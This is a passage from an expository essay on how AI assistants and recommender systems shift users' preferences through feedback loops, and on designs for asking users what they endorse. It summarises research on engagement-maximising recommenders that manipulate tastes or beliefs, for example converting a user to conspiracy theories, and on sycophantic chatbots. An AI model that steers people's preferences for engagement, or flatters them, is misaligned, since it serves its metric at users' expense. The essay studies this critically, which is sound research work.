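The number a, between 0 and 1, determines how far her habits move each week toward what the assistant offered. Suppose a is 0.2, and the assistant always offers first whatever she has been asking for more often. If she starts by asking for solutions in 55 percent of sessions, the assistant offers them first every time, and in week 2 she asks for them in 0.55 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.55) = 64 percent of sessions. The table compares her with a student who starts by asking for hints in 55 percent of sessions.

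| Week | Requests for solutions, starting at 55% | Requests for solutions, starting at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 71% | 29% |
| 4 | 77% | 23% |
| 5 | 82% | 18% |
| 6 | 85% | 15% |

The two students start 10 percentage points apart and end about 70 apart. In week 6, the first student asks for solutions 85 percent of the time. Chance alone could also start this process. A student equally likely to ask for either kind of help would still have a 75 percent chance of asking for one more often than the other in her first ten sessions.

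The lean grows only because the assistant exaggerates it. If the assistant offered solutions first in exactly 55 percent of sessions, sₜ would equal pₜ and the lean would stay the same.

A student who had wanted solutions 85 percent of the time from the start would produce the same log in week 6. The full record would show that the first student's requests for solutions rose, but they could also have risen because the exercises got harder or because she decided to spend her time on another course. To find the cause, an observer would need to know what she would have asked for if the assistant had offered hints first, which it never did.

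*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes the general problem that a system can record how people react when it steps in, but not whether they needed help when it stays silent. To estimate from a log what would have happened under a different policy, researchers need some deliberate variation in the system's actions and the probability with which it chose each one. If a student's assistant offered a hint first in a random tenth of sessions, its log would show how the offer affected her request that evening. Measuring the effect on her habits would require varying the offers for weeks at a time, across many students.

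A preference can persist even if the user would not have formed it without the assistant, though designers of personalized systems often treat persistence as reassuring. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examines 1,554 records of how interest in a category developed over time. It classifies 77 percent as "reinforced" because the user kept coming back, and describes such preferences as "usually safe to treat as long-term". That is reasonable for predicting the next request. The student's habit in week 6 is real, but she might not have formed it without the assistant.

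The feedback loop can also leave users bored. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, describes a mathematical model by the economist Samsun Knight, in which people come to enjoy a style through moderate exposure and tire of it after too much. One simulated curator treats high engagement as a sign of quality and ignores the familiarity its own recommendations created. It eventually stops trying new styles, a choice its data seem to support because unfamiliar styles do badly at first. In the simulations, users were better off in the long run when the curator made moderate random errors, which gave them a rest from their favorites and time to acquire new tastes. Knight's model involved no human participants.

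There is evidence that a system's influence can be logged as a user's choice. Gauthier and colleagues traced lasting follows to X's algorithm, including follows of conservative political activists. Participants' political opinions also became more conservative, although the researchers detected no effect on partisanship. A recommender later trained on these follows would have no way to identify them as prompted by an earlier algorithm.

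### Predicting the shift before release

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose that developers estimate how a recommender will change users' preferences before they release it. They trained a model on records of what past recommenders had shown people and what those people picked. The model estimates a user's current preferences and how further recommendations would change them. The researchers could then simulate a new recommender step by step to predict how its users' preferences would shift.

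To judge whether a shift was worrying, they compared the user's shifted preferences with two baselines they considered fairly safe: her initial preferences, and the preferences she would develop if a recommender showed her items at random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. They measured the shift as the difference between how much the shifted user valued the items she chose and how much a user with the baseline preferences would have valued them. If the shifted user valued them at 8 and the baseline user would have valued them at 3, the shift would be 5.

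They then trained one recommender to maximize long-term engagement alone, and another to maximize the sum of all three values in this table.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Trained on engagement alone | Trained with the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Her initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Her preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

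The first recommender drove users toward a narrow set of tastes that made their choices more predictable. Those users engaged heavily with items they would earlier have considered worthless. Including the baselines prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. A recommender that planned only one step ahead also shifted preferences, but less.

Carroll and colleagues simulated the users and designed them so that manipulation would be rewarded. The method also relies on the economists' choice formula, so it would count a growing temptation as a growing preference. It penalizes good changes along with bad ones, so an assistant that taught the student to enjoy programming would lose points. The researchers accept this because they would rather flag some harmless shifts than miss harmful ones.

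### Whose preferences count

A baseline doesn't settle which preferences are right when a person's earlier and later ones disagree. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this question with a modified Markov decision process. In the standard version, a system's actions change the situation, and a fixed reward function scores the results. The modified version adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function. The best policy therefore depends on which of these reward functions is used to score the results.

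Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently scores seeing them at −100, but as a believer he would score it at +100. If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that step, three steps of conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so under this rule the system should convert him. Recommenders that maximize engagement over long periods come close to following this rule.

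Letting his final self judge everything makes matters worse, because his original objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant that maximized her eventual satisfaction might find it easier to soothe her worries than to keep encouraging her to eat well. She would end up sincerely content with a diet that would have horrified her earlier self.

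If a system is judged by a person's initial preferences, it gains nothing by changing them, but it may keep him from changing them himself. A therapy chatbot that served Charlie's initial preferences could encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar objection at the level of society, where a system that closely follows historical preferences will gradually become outdated.

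Serving a person's initial preferences can also turn them into someone who hates the result. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will motivate him to become one. He will then dislike the life, but the assistant will keep pushing him to continue.

Relying instead on a reflective self who is unbiased and well informed, much like the ideal advisor, requires somebody to decide which reflective self is the correct one. Derek's problem can also return. If his reflective self wants him to be a poet, satisfying that wish could still change Derek so that he no longer shares it.

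Making the system plan less far ahead rules out slow manipulation, but it doesn't solve the whole problem, because it favors tricks that work immediately, such as clickbait, even though they lose users' trust later.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule, under which the system may act only if the person would consider the result at least as good as inaction from every state of mind they could reach. For Bob, this rule permits the system only to leave him alone. The mathematics can't show whether the earlier or the later Bob is mistaken. If the same numbers described opera instead of conspiracy theories, many people would side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

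### How talking to AI changes whom people want to talk to

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather share it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Among the 944 people in the analysis, AI clearly outperformed human listeners only for those who had said they preferred AI.

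Afterward, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. A gap also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human. By the paper's counts, about 68 percent of the AI group and 62 percent of the human group had chosen AI beforehand, so most of the overall gap came from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again. This comparison is rough because the questions before and after differed slightly, but it suggests that people were drawn toward whichever partner they had just tried.

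Some of this was ordinary learning. People who had wanted a human but got AI found it more supportive than they had expected, and it makes sense to reconsider an option that turns out better than you thought.

The same paper reports a month-long experiment with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the experiment, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with AI and, separately, whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

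| Topics | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Daily use alone didn't shift preferences toward AI, since the non-personal group hardly changed. This is fairly good evidence that the content of the conversations mattered. The personal group already favored AI more at the start, but the difference remained after adjusting for this. A larger concern is that fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled are in the analysis. The study also measured only stated preferences and didn't record whom participants later turned to. Even in the personal group, far more people would still choose a human than AI.

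In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied how sycophantic AI affects people's relationships with other people. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Participants with an AI were asked to have 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters where uncritical agreement could do harm.

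Participants with the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact than those with the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but they didn't spend less time with other people. They felt only 0.13 points more understood by people than by the AI, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group. The researchers found no effect on how understood participants felt by other people or on their intellectual humility.

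In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic AI. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A system that learned from this choice would become more sycophantic. Its users might then find their friends less satisfying and return to it more often, so logged use would grow even if its advice had not improved. The experiments support separate steps of this loop, but none followed the same people through the whole loop.

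### Exposure and personalization

These effects didn't depend on personalization. The shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues used a single conversation, and Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat history every time. In the Google DeepMind trial, repeated exposure explained several of the changes better than personalization did.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a 20-session trial that varied personalization separately from how strongly the AI sought a relationship. According to a summary by Akbulut and colleagues, access to earlier chats made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool, but had no effect on how appealing they found it or on their social and emotional health.

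Personalization may affect the direction of a change more than its size. In the worked example, an assistant that offered solutions first to everyone would have moved both students toward solutions, to 85 and 82 percent by week 6, whereas personalization moved them in opposite directions. A personalized loop can move many individuals a long way while leaving the average unchanged, so its effects may be harder to notice than those of a harmful default that affects everyone in the same way.

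### Acceptable and unacceptable change

Teachers and friends change people's preferences too, and we usually thank them for it. If it were wrong to influence preferences, most education would be wrong. A tutor who gives a student only hints for a month may leave her enjoying problems she used to dread. Knight points out that many listeners found hip-hop abrasive until they learned how to listen to it.

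This reply defeats any general objection to preference change, but some methods of changing preferences are still objectionable. We would object to a teacher who steered pupils toward whatever was easiest to grade, even if the pupils came to like it. The simulated recommender did something similar when it moved users toward tastes that made them predictable.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will shape preferences and try to say which changes are acceptable. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. They then propose five constraints on a system that is trying to improve someone's well-being:

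| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers stays below a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | The person, judging at the end, doesn't regret how things went |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences don't move too far or too fast from where a baseline policy would have taken them |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences don't increase |
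| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it protects her future options |

Reflective endorsement alone isn't enough to establish that a system changed someone's preferences acceptably. Kanwal and Tran define it by the person's final preferences, so Alice passes the test once her assistant has soothed her worries, and Bob passes once he is a believer. Their approval is sincere, but it can't show that the system's influence was acceptable, because that influence produced it.

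The other constraints rule out some of these cases. If the assistant calmed Alice by telling her that fast food was harmless, it would violate epistemic integrity. If it merely led her to care less about her health, it might not violate that constraint, and it could even increase her inner coherence by ending the conflict between her diet and her values.

Bounded influence can be tested on the student by comparing her assistant with a baseline assistant that offers hints first and solutions first equally often. With the baseline, she would ask for solutions 53 percent of the time by week 4, instead of 77 percent. The gaps for weeks 2 to 4 are 10, 18 and 24 points, which add up to 52, so a total limit of 50 would force her assistant to change course by week 4. But a tutor who always offered hints first would shift her requests equally far in the other direction and exceed the limit in the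 same week.

Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline in education. If that tutor offered hints first, the hint-giving assistant would have no gap. This baseline seems sensible, but whoever picks it is then the one judging that hints are better. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline and the limits open, and say that their constraints are not the only defensible ones.

Empowerment under uncertainty constrains the assistant less as its influence on the student grows, unless the assistant also treats that influence as a reason for doubt. This is because the feedback loop raises the student's requests from 55 to 85 percent, which gives the assistant more reason to be confident about what she wants.

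Requiring approval beforehand as well as afterward would exclude Alice's case, because she had told the assistant to refuse. It would allow the case of a student who asks for help learning to enjoy hard problems. But it would also exclude some welcome changes, since a listener who dislikes hip-hop may never ask to be taught to like it. Such cases have to rely more on later endorsement, which is more convincing when the person knows how the taste arose and has tried the alternative. If the student spent several weeks with an assistant that offered hints first and still wanted finished solutions, her preference would be harder to dismiss as a product of the loop.

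## Asking users what they endorse

An assistant can't tell from a log what the student thinks of her habits, but it can ask her. The table shows the main ways to do this. They differ in what the system asks, when it asks, and what it does with the answer.

| Design | What the system asks | When | What it does with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | How she wants the assistant to behave | At the start, or when she opens the settings | Applies the instruction to later conversations |
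| Correctable profile | Whether its conclusions about her are right | After it has drawn some | Removes or changes those she rejects |
| Pattern question | Whether a habit should set the default | After enough sessions to show a habit | Changes what happens when she doesn't specify |
| Delayed evaluation | What she now thinks of an earlier answer | After she has acted on it | Compares it with her first rating |
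| Plain-language feed control | What she wants to see more or less of | Whenever she likes | Adjusts the ranking |

### Instructions written in advance

The student can write a standing instruction when no exercise is due. If she decides on "hints first" on a Sunday afternoon, present bias affects her less than it would at 11 p.m. on a Wednesday. Such statements can also last. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues let participants edit what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, and 47 percent made changes, usually small ones. Some may have kept their text partly because they had written it themselves.

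A harder problem is that people often don't know in advance what to ask for. *Promptile* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) interviewed nine experienced ChatGPT users and collected 1,445 of their prompts. The participants had changed their instructions as they saw results. One first asked for a narrative presentation that newcomers to a topic could follow, but eventually settled on "storytelling expression for academic settings" and kept using the phrase. Another said that a prompt that performed badly wasn't worth saving, even if it expressed what they wanted. A standing instruction is therefore partly a statement of a goal and partly a technique for getting good results from a particular model.

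Promptile, which Wan and colleagues built, searches a user's chat history for instructions that seem to have worked and stores each one with the kind of task it belongs to. When the user starts a similar task, a panel shows the relevant instructions, and she can keep, remove or rearrange them before they take effect. She doesn't have to repeat herself, and she can see what the system has inferred.

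But Promptile measures success by what happened in the same conversations. The student's "just the code" would probably pass, because she got the code and left satisfied. The panel would then offer her the habit in her own words, and she might accept it without remembering that she had wanted to change it. A better standing instruction would include a purpose and an end date, such as "hints first until the exam, unless something is due that night".

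### Profiles that users can correct

Dash and colleagues describe a ChatGPT user who asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy during the day. ChatGPT stored a memory that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. He may have been planning to do that, or he may just have been tired that week. If he sees the memory, he can correct it in a few seconds. People may particularly want the chance to correct what a system infers about their psychology. Participants in PRISM-X rated personalization based on psychological characteristics among the least acceptable kinds.

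Memory notes are written in sentences, but a preference model stores what it learns as numbers. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method for turning those numbers into statements that users can edit. A language model first lists reasons for choosing each option in a pair, such as two films. After doing this for many pairs, it groups the reasons into ten or fifteen dimensions, such as "humor intensity" and "emotional depth", and rates every option on each one. The method then finds the direction in the preference model's numbers that best matches each dimension.

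When someone chooses between two films, the system picks three dimensions on which the films differ most. For each, it shows a provisional conclusion, for instance that she loves highly emotional films. One version of the method lets her keep or remove each conclusion, and another lets her change its level on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

Asking users helps because a choice between two options seldom shows why the user made it. A finished program is quicker, more complete and less work for the student than a hint. A model might conclude from her 34 requests that she likes all three qualities. If asked, she could keep "likes quick answers" and remove "likes answers that leave her nothing to work out".

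The method combines her choices and her edits by finding the weights θ that minimize

misfit(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The misfit measures how badly the weights explain her choices. θ̄ summarizes her edits, λ penalizes large weights, and μ sets how much the edits count.

Suppose, in a simplified example with one dimension, that the student's choices alone suggest a weight of +1 on finished solutions, while her edits suggest −1. Let λ be 0, let μ be 5, and let the misfit after n choices be (n/2)(θ − 1)². The best weight is then (n − 5)/(n + 5), which is 0 after five choices and 0.74 after 34, when her habit has largely overridden her correction. This is sensible if the aim is to predict her next request. But if she was using the edits to say what she endorses, repeating the habit shouldn't make them count for less. A designer could avoid this by storing endorsements separately from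 predictions.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. Even without edits, compared with using the same number of random dimensions, using the named dimensions raised prediction accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The table shows what the edits added. Positive numbers in the last column mean that people preferred the profile with their edits to one based only on their choices.

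| Choices and type of edit | Change in accuracy from edits | Preference for the edited profile |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change the level | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 points (could be chance) | +1.07 |
| Films, change the level | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

For films, people who could keep or remove conclusions clearly preferred the edited profile, although it didn't predict their choices any better. The description of themselves that people endorse can therefore differ from what predicts their behavior. They may also have preferred the edited profile because it reflected the edits they had just made. The two columns also describe differently tuned models, because Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the original settings gave edits too much weight and chose new ones for the accuracy tests.

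### A question about a pattern

The student's assistant could also ask her directly about the 34 requests. The obvious wording is "You usually ask for full solutions. Should I keep giving them?" This treats the habit as normal and makes "yes" the easiest answer. "No" might sound like an invitation to refuse her in future. Here is a version that leads her in the other direction:

> You told me you wanted to learn, but you keep asking for full solutions. Would you like me to help you break that habit?

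The word "but" accuses her of inconsistency, and "break that habit" assumes that the habit is bad. A student who had decided that finished programs suit her would have to defend herself before she could say so. A better version gives her the facts and asks about one specific default:

> In your last 40 sessions, you asked for a finished solution 34 times and a hint six times. You also once wrote that you wanted to learn to solve problems yourself. Until your exam, what should I do when you don't say which you want? I can give a solution, give a hint first, show both, or ask you each time. You can still ask for either one at any time.

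Even this isn't perfectly neutral. Her old remark may make her feel obliged to live up to it, but leaving it out would hide a relevant fact. A developer could show half of the users a version without the remark and see how much the answers differ. If they differed a lot, neither version would be good evidence of a settled view.

The assistant should ask when she is calm and has time to think, such as on a free afternoon. It should store the date, the options and her answer, because a summary such as "prefers hints" would omit the end date and the fact that she was choosing only a default. If she picks finished solutions, the assistant should accept that, because asking repeatedly until she picked hints would pressure her.

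### Asking again after the consequences

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built BITE, a browser extension for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that collects two evaluations of the same conversation. A language model checks whether each conversation fits one of nine topics that often lead to action, such as travel, shopping, job applications and homework. If it does, a small window asks the user to rate the answer on qualities such as relevance, accuracy and trustworthiness. The user can ignore the window without penalty.

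BITE then searches the emails she opens in Gmail for a later event that might be connected. An email counts if it belongs to the same topic and shares enough words with the earlier conversation. The number of different words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in at least one, must exceed 0.5. If the conversation and the email each contain 60 different words, they must have more than 40 in common.

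This rule is simple enough to run in a browser, but it must miss many connections. An email with 100 different words can't match a conversation with 300, because the score can't exceed 100/300. An email with the student's exam mark would probably share few words with a conversation about sorting programs. A match also doesn't show that the user followed the AI's advice, or that the advice caused whatever the email describes.

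When BITE finds a match, it shows the user the original request and answer. It then asks whether the conversation influenced her decision and whether she would now rate it differently. It asks for access to her browsing history only after these questions, and the list of sites, page titles and times stays on her computer until then. It requests only visits to sites relevant to the event, made between the conversation and the email. She can agree or refuse each time.

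Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, mostly about homework, and 71 of them received both ratings. The second rating came an average of 44 hours after the first. The table shows how the ratings changed.

| Quality | Ratings that changed | Rose | Fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | Above 0.1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
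| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | Above 0.1 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Most changes lowered the AI's rating. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force. Checking could also raise a rating. After reading several papers for a school project, another participant decided that the AI's answer was more accurate and relevant than he had first thought.

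These results show that delayed evaluation is feasible, but they are weak evidence about how people's judgments usually change. All 71 pairs of ratings came from eight people, so one or two unusual participants could have produced much of the pattern. Of the five qualities tested, only trust passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and it would not pass after a standard correction for multiple tests. If people's first ratings were near the top of the scale, later ones had more room to fall than to rise. The other 111 conversations had no second rating, and their ratings may have changed differently.

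BITE may also have changed the opinions it recorded. One participant said the repeated surveys made her more aware of how readily AI affirms people, which made her more critical. Hindsight can also distort a second rating. For example, a student who fails an exam might blame the assistant for her lack of sleep.

After two days, the student may know that a program doesn't run, but it is too soon for her to discover that she hasn't learned to write one. It would be better to wait until she gets her exam mark. The assistant could then show her one or two of the solutions she had approved of and ask whether she would want the same kind of help again. BITE doesn't use its ratings to change any model, so it remains unknown whether training on delayed evaluations would produce better answers.

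### Feed controls in plain language

Social media companies have started to let people describe what they want to see. In December 2025 Instagram introduced Your Algorithm, which shows a user the topics Instagram thinks she likes and lets her correct that profile by typing in what she wants to see more or less of. On Threads, which the same company owns, a user can write a public post that starts with "Dear Algo" and describes what she wants. The request affects her feed for three days.

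An expiry date suits a passing interest, such as a tournament, but not a lasting aim like seeing fewer diet videos. Making the request public may also encourage people to ask for what looks good to their followers. And someone who asks for fewer diet videos may still watch the ones that appear. The control reflects what she endorses only if the ranking gives her request more weight than her viewing history. Platforms' experience with earlier controls suggests most people won't use the new ones, so the default will still matter more than the controls.

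### How well statements predict choices

All of these designs assume that people's answers add something to the record of their behavior. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this assumption with the PRISM data from 2023. It covered 1,396 people who had said how much they valued seven qualities in AI responses, such as factuality, creativity and safety, and had then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models.

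Ratings depended heavily on features that the survey hadn't mentioned. Among answers to the same request, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher out of 100 on average. Lists and headings were also associated with higher ratings, and refusal language with lower ones. The researchers represented each of the seven qualities by one measurable text feature, such as the count of numbers and capitalized words for factuality. On average, people who said they valued a quality gave its text feature only 0.09 points more weight than others did, which could easily be due to chance.

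The mismatch is weak evidence that people lack self-knowledge, because the text features were poor substitutes for what people meant. Capitalized words were almost unrelated to how factual people thought an answer was. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each model, stated priorities did match the ratings. People who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. Someone who says she values factual answers may therefore be right that she rewards answers that seem factual, without knowing that length contributes to that impression.

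People who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in others, including later ones, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. Their rankings of the seven broad qualities had no such connection with length. The researchers found the requests for shorter or longer answers with automatic rules that missed about four in five, so the exact strength of the connection is uncertain. Still, asking users "Do you want short answers?" on a settings page would probably be more informative than asking "How important is helpfulness?"

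Personal information barely improved predictions. Given two answers to the same request, a model that knew nothing about the person picked the one they would rate higher 65.8 percent of the time. Adding the person's comments from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and no other personal information helped more. Behavior did no better than these statements, since adding the person's past ratings of particular models also raised accuracy by 0.13 points, a gain that could have been chance. A better general model raised it by 1.11 points. Most people had only about six conversations, and a longer record might help more.

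Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) report a sharper conflict in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*. They described 16 work emails that varied in urgency, effort to reply, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Fifty professionals each saw 15 pairs of these emails and chose which email in each pair they would rather have AI draft a reply to. Afterward, they ranked the four factors by importance.

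On average, participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no overall relationship with their choices. Only effort clearly predicted them. A rule based on the stated ranking predicted 57.7 percent of choices, slightly fewer than the 58.9 percent predicted by treating all four factors as equally important. A rule based on behavior predicted 61.3 percent. Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from behavior instead of asking people to specify when they want help.

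The study supports this less strongly than the researchers suggest. People ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, where 1 is most important, but the rule based on statements gave them weights of 40 and 30 percent. The rule based on behavior had an advantage because its weights came from the same choices it was used to predict. The emails were also imaginary, so nobody was under real time pressure, and urgency might matter more at work than it did in the study.

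*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) compared readers' stated tastes in fiction and poetry with their actual choices. Sixty readers answered questions about their reading habits and tastes, then chose one passage from each of 100 pairs of short passages. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the remaining ten with 75.8 percent accuracy. The best method that used stated tastes reached 62 to 63 percent.

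That gap is probably much too large. The researchers trained each personal model for ten rounds and reported the round that did best on the test choices. With only ten choices to predict, the best round will look good partly by luck. A model that guessed at random, independently in each round, would average about 74 percent in its best round. Successive rounds are similar, so the real distortion is smaller. But a simpler model without this selection predicted about 62 percent of choices from a reader's earlier ones, no better than the best method using stated tastes.

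The questions in *LiteraryTaste* were also broad. If a reader says she likes crime novels with rich characters, that doesn't help much to predict which of two 150-word passages she will prefer, especially if one is a poem. Together, the three studies give good reason to doubt that general statements of taste predict particular choices. They don't show that behavior always predicts those choices better, and they suggest that more specific questions would help.

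### When prediction is the wrong test

When a user says "I want AI's help most when an email is urgent," she is describing her behavior, and her choices can show that the description is false. If she instead says "I'd like to use AI for urgent emails and write the others myself," she is stating a decision about how to act. If she then asks for help with a long email that isn't urgent, she has gone against that decision but may still stand by it.

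The student says she wants to learn, but this predicts her requests poorly. We would expect that if she endorses learning and often gives in to temptation, but also if she never meant what she said, so the mismatch doesn't help us decide between these explanations. If her words always matched her requests, there would be little reason to ask her.

The ratings in PRISM and the choices in the other two studies were also immediate judgments. A user who prefers a longer answer at first sight may not be glad of its length later. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, recommending articles that people ideally wanted to read led to fewer clicks but left them feeling better off. So what people say they want can predict their later judgment better than it predicts their clicks.

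Evidence can still count against a claim of endorsement. If the student endorses learning, she should say so again after informed reflection, and her answer shouldn't depend much on how the assistant words the question. She should sometimes act on this preference when that is easy, for example by setting hints as the default in advance. After a few weeks of hints, she should still think the trial was worthwhile. If she fails most of these tests, the assistant should stop treating her original remark as an endorsed preference.

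### Unreliable answers and how to improve them

People tend to give answers that reflect well on them, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Lai and colleagues think it helps explain why their participants emphasized urgency. Asking for help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. When participants explained each choice on the spot, they mentioned time pressure in about 20 percent of their reasons. In reflections at the end of the study, 66 percent of participants mentioned it. Urgent emails may also be easier to remember, since they are stressful.

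The two explanations call for different remedies. If the student is embarrassed, the assistant can present both answers as reasonable, for instance by saying that some people learn well by studying finished programs. It should also tell her truthfully whether her teacher can see her answer. If the problem is her memory, it can show her what she did. Asking soon after a choice gives her less time to forget her reasons, but she needs more time to judge the consequences.

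Leading questions are easier to fix. A developer can test several wordings on different users, as with the pattern question, and discard those that push answers in one direction. Question order may matter less than wording. In PRISM, changing a quality's place in the survey shifted its rated importance by no more than 1.4 points out of 100. That finding may not apply to a menu of four options, so the assistant should still vary the order of the options.

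Too many questions make people careless. Chung and colleagues discarded the answers of two early participants who had spent less than ten seconds on each pair of passages. Participants in the BITE study completed a daily survey as well as the ratings, and one of them wrote, "Nothing too thought provoking today". BITE reduces the burden by asking only about certain topics and letting people dismiss its questions. An assistant could go further by asking at most one question a month and stopping after two dismissals. It shouldn't count a dismissal as agreement. Even one question may not be worth the interruption if the answer would change little.

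People can also consent out of habit, as some do when they click "accept" on every website. The version of From Weights to Words in which people change levels is vulnerable to this, because the system selects a level in advance. If someone submits the form without reading it, the system records the model's guess as her own feedback. It would be safer to leave the levels blank and let her skip any of them.

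BITE's separate requests for browsing data are useful because each one concerns an event the user has just been thinking about. But a user who got dozens of them might start to approve them automatically. Three of the eight participants wanted finer control, such as choosing which web addresses to share, but that would add more decisions. A reasonable compromise is to ask rarely, make refusing as easy as agreeing, and let each permission expire. For the student, "hints first" could expire on the day of her exam, and the assistant would have to ask again before continuing it.

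## Deciding what to do when habits and endorsements conflict

A usage log contains many acts whose meaning is uncertain and few clear statements of what the user thinks of them. A designer can use those statements to work out what the acts usually mean, but still has to decide what the assistant should do when it isn't sure what a particular person endorses.

### Using a rare signal to interpret common ones

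Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, developed a way to do this and applied it to Twitter notifications. They treat value as a hidden variable V, because a user either values a notification or doesn't, and the log never records which. They estimate the probability that she values it, given everything she did with it. This requires assuming the meaning of one behavior, which they call the anchor. They chose pressing the "See less often" button on a notification, and assumed that nobody does this to something they value.

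Suppose people click on 100,000 notifications, value 60,000 of them, and press "See less often" on 1,200. Assuming they press the button only on notifications they don't value, they press it on 3 percent of the 40,000 unwelcome ones. Now suppose people both click and retweet 10,000 notifications and press the button on 30 of them. If the 3 percent rate still applies, about 30/0.03 = 1,000 were unwelcome, so people valued about 90 percent of these notifications. The same calculation works for replies or viewing time, so nobody has to guess how many clicks a retweet is worth.

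The figure of 60,000 has to come from another source. Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter's algorithm had chosen with others that Twitter had sent at random. They assumed that users valued half of the chosen notifications and none of the random ones, so they could use the click rate for random notifications as an estimate of the click rate for unwelcome ones. They call this a rough estimate to use with care. An algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them without providing more value.

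They fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users, with these results:

| What the user did | Estimated probability that she valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Turned notifications off | 0 |
| Clicked on it in the app | 0.65 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.69 |
| Watched a video in the tweet | 0.77 |
| Followed a link in the tweet | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.93 |
| Stayed on the tweet for more than 12 seconds | 0.95 |

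The researchers set the starting probability at 0.5, so these numbers are more useful as a ranking than as estimates of the share of notifications people really valued. The model also accounts for combinations of behaviors. A long stay in the app raised the probability to 0.91 if the user had opened the notification from her home screen, but left it at 0.64 if she had clicked on it in the app. The difference makes sense because someone already using the app may have stayed for other reasons.

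The method relies on three assumptions about the anchor, and each could fail.

| Assumption | A way it could fail |
|---|---|
| How often people press the button depends on whether they value the notification, whatever else they did | Some users press it on everything to shorten a crowded list |
| Pressing the button doesn't affect other logged behavior | Having pressed it once, a user decides to turn all notifications off |
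| A press is equally good evidence whatever the user did beforehand | People who press it without opening the tweet would have liked some of those tweets |

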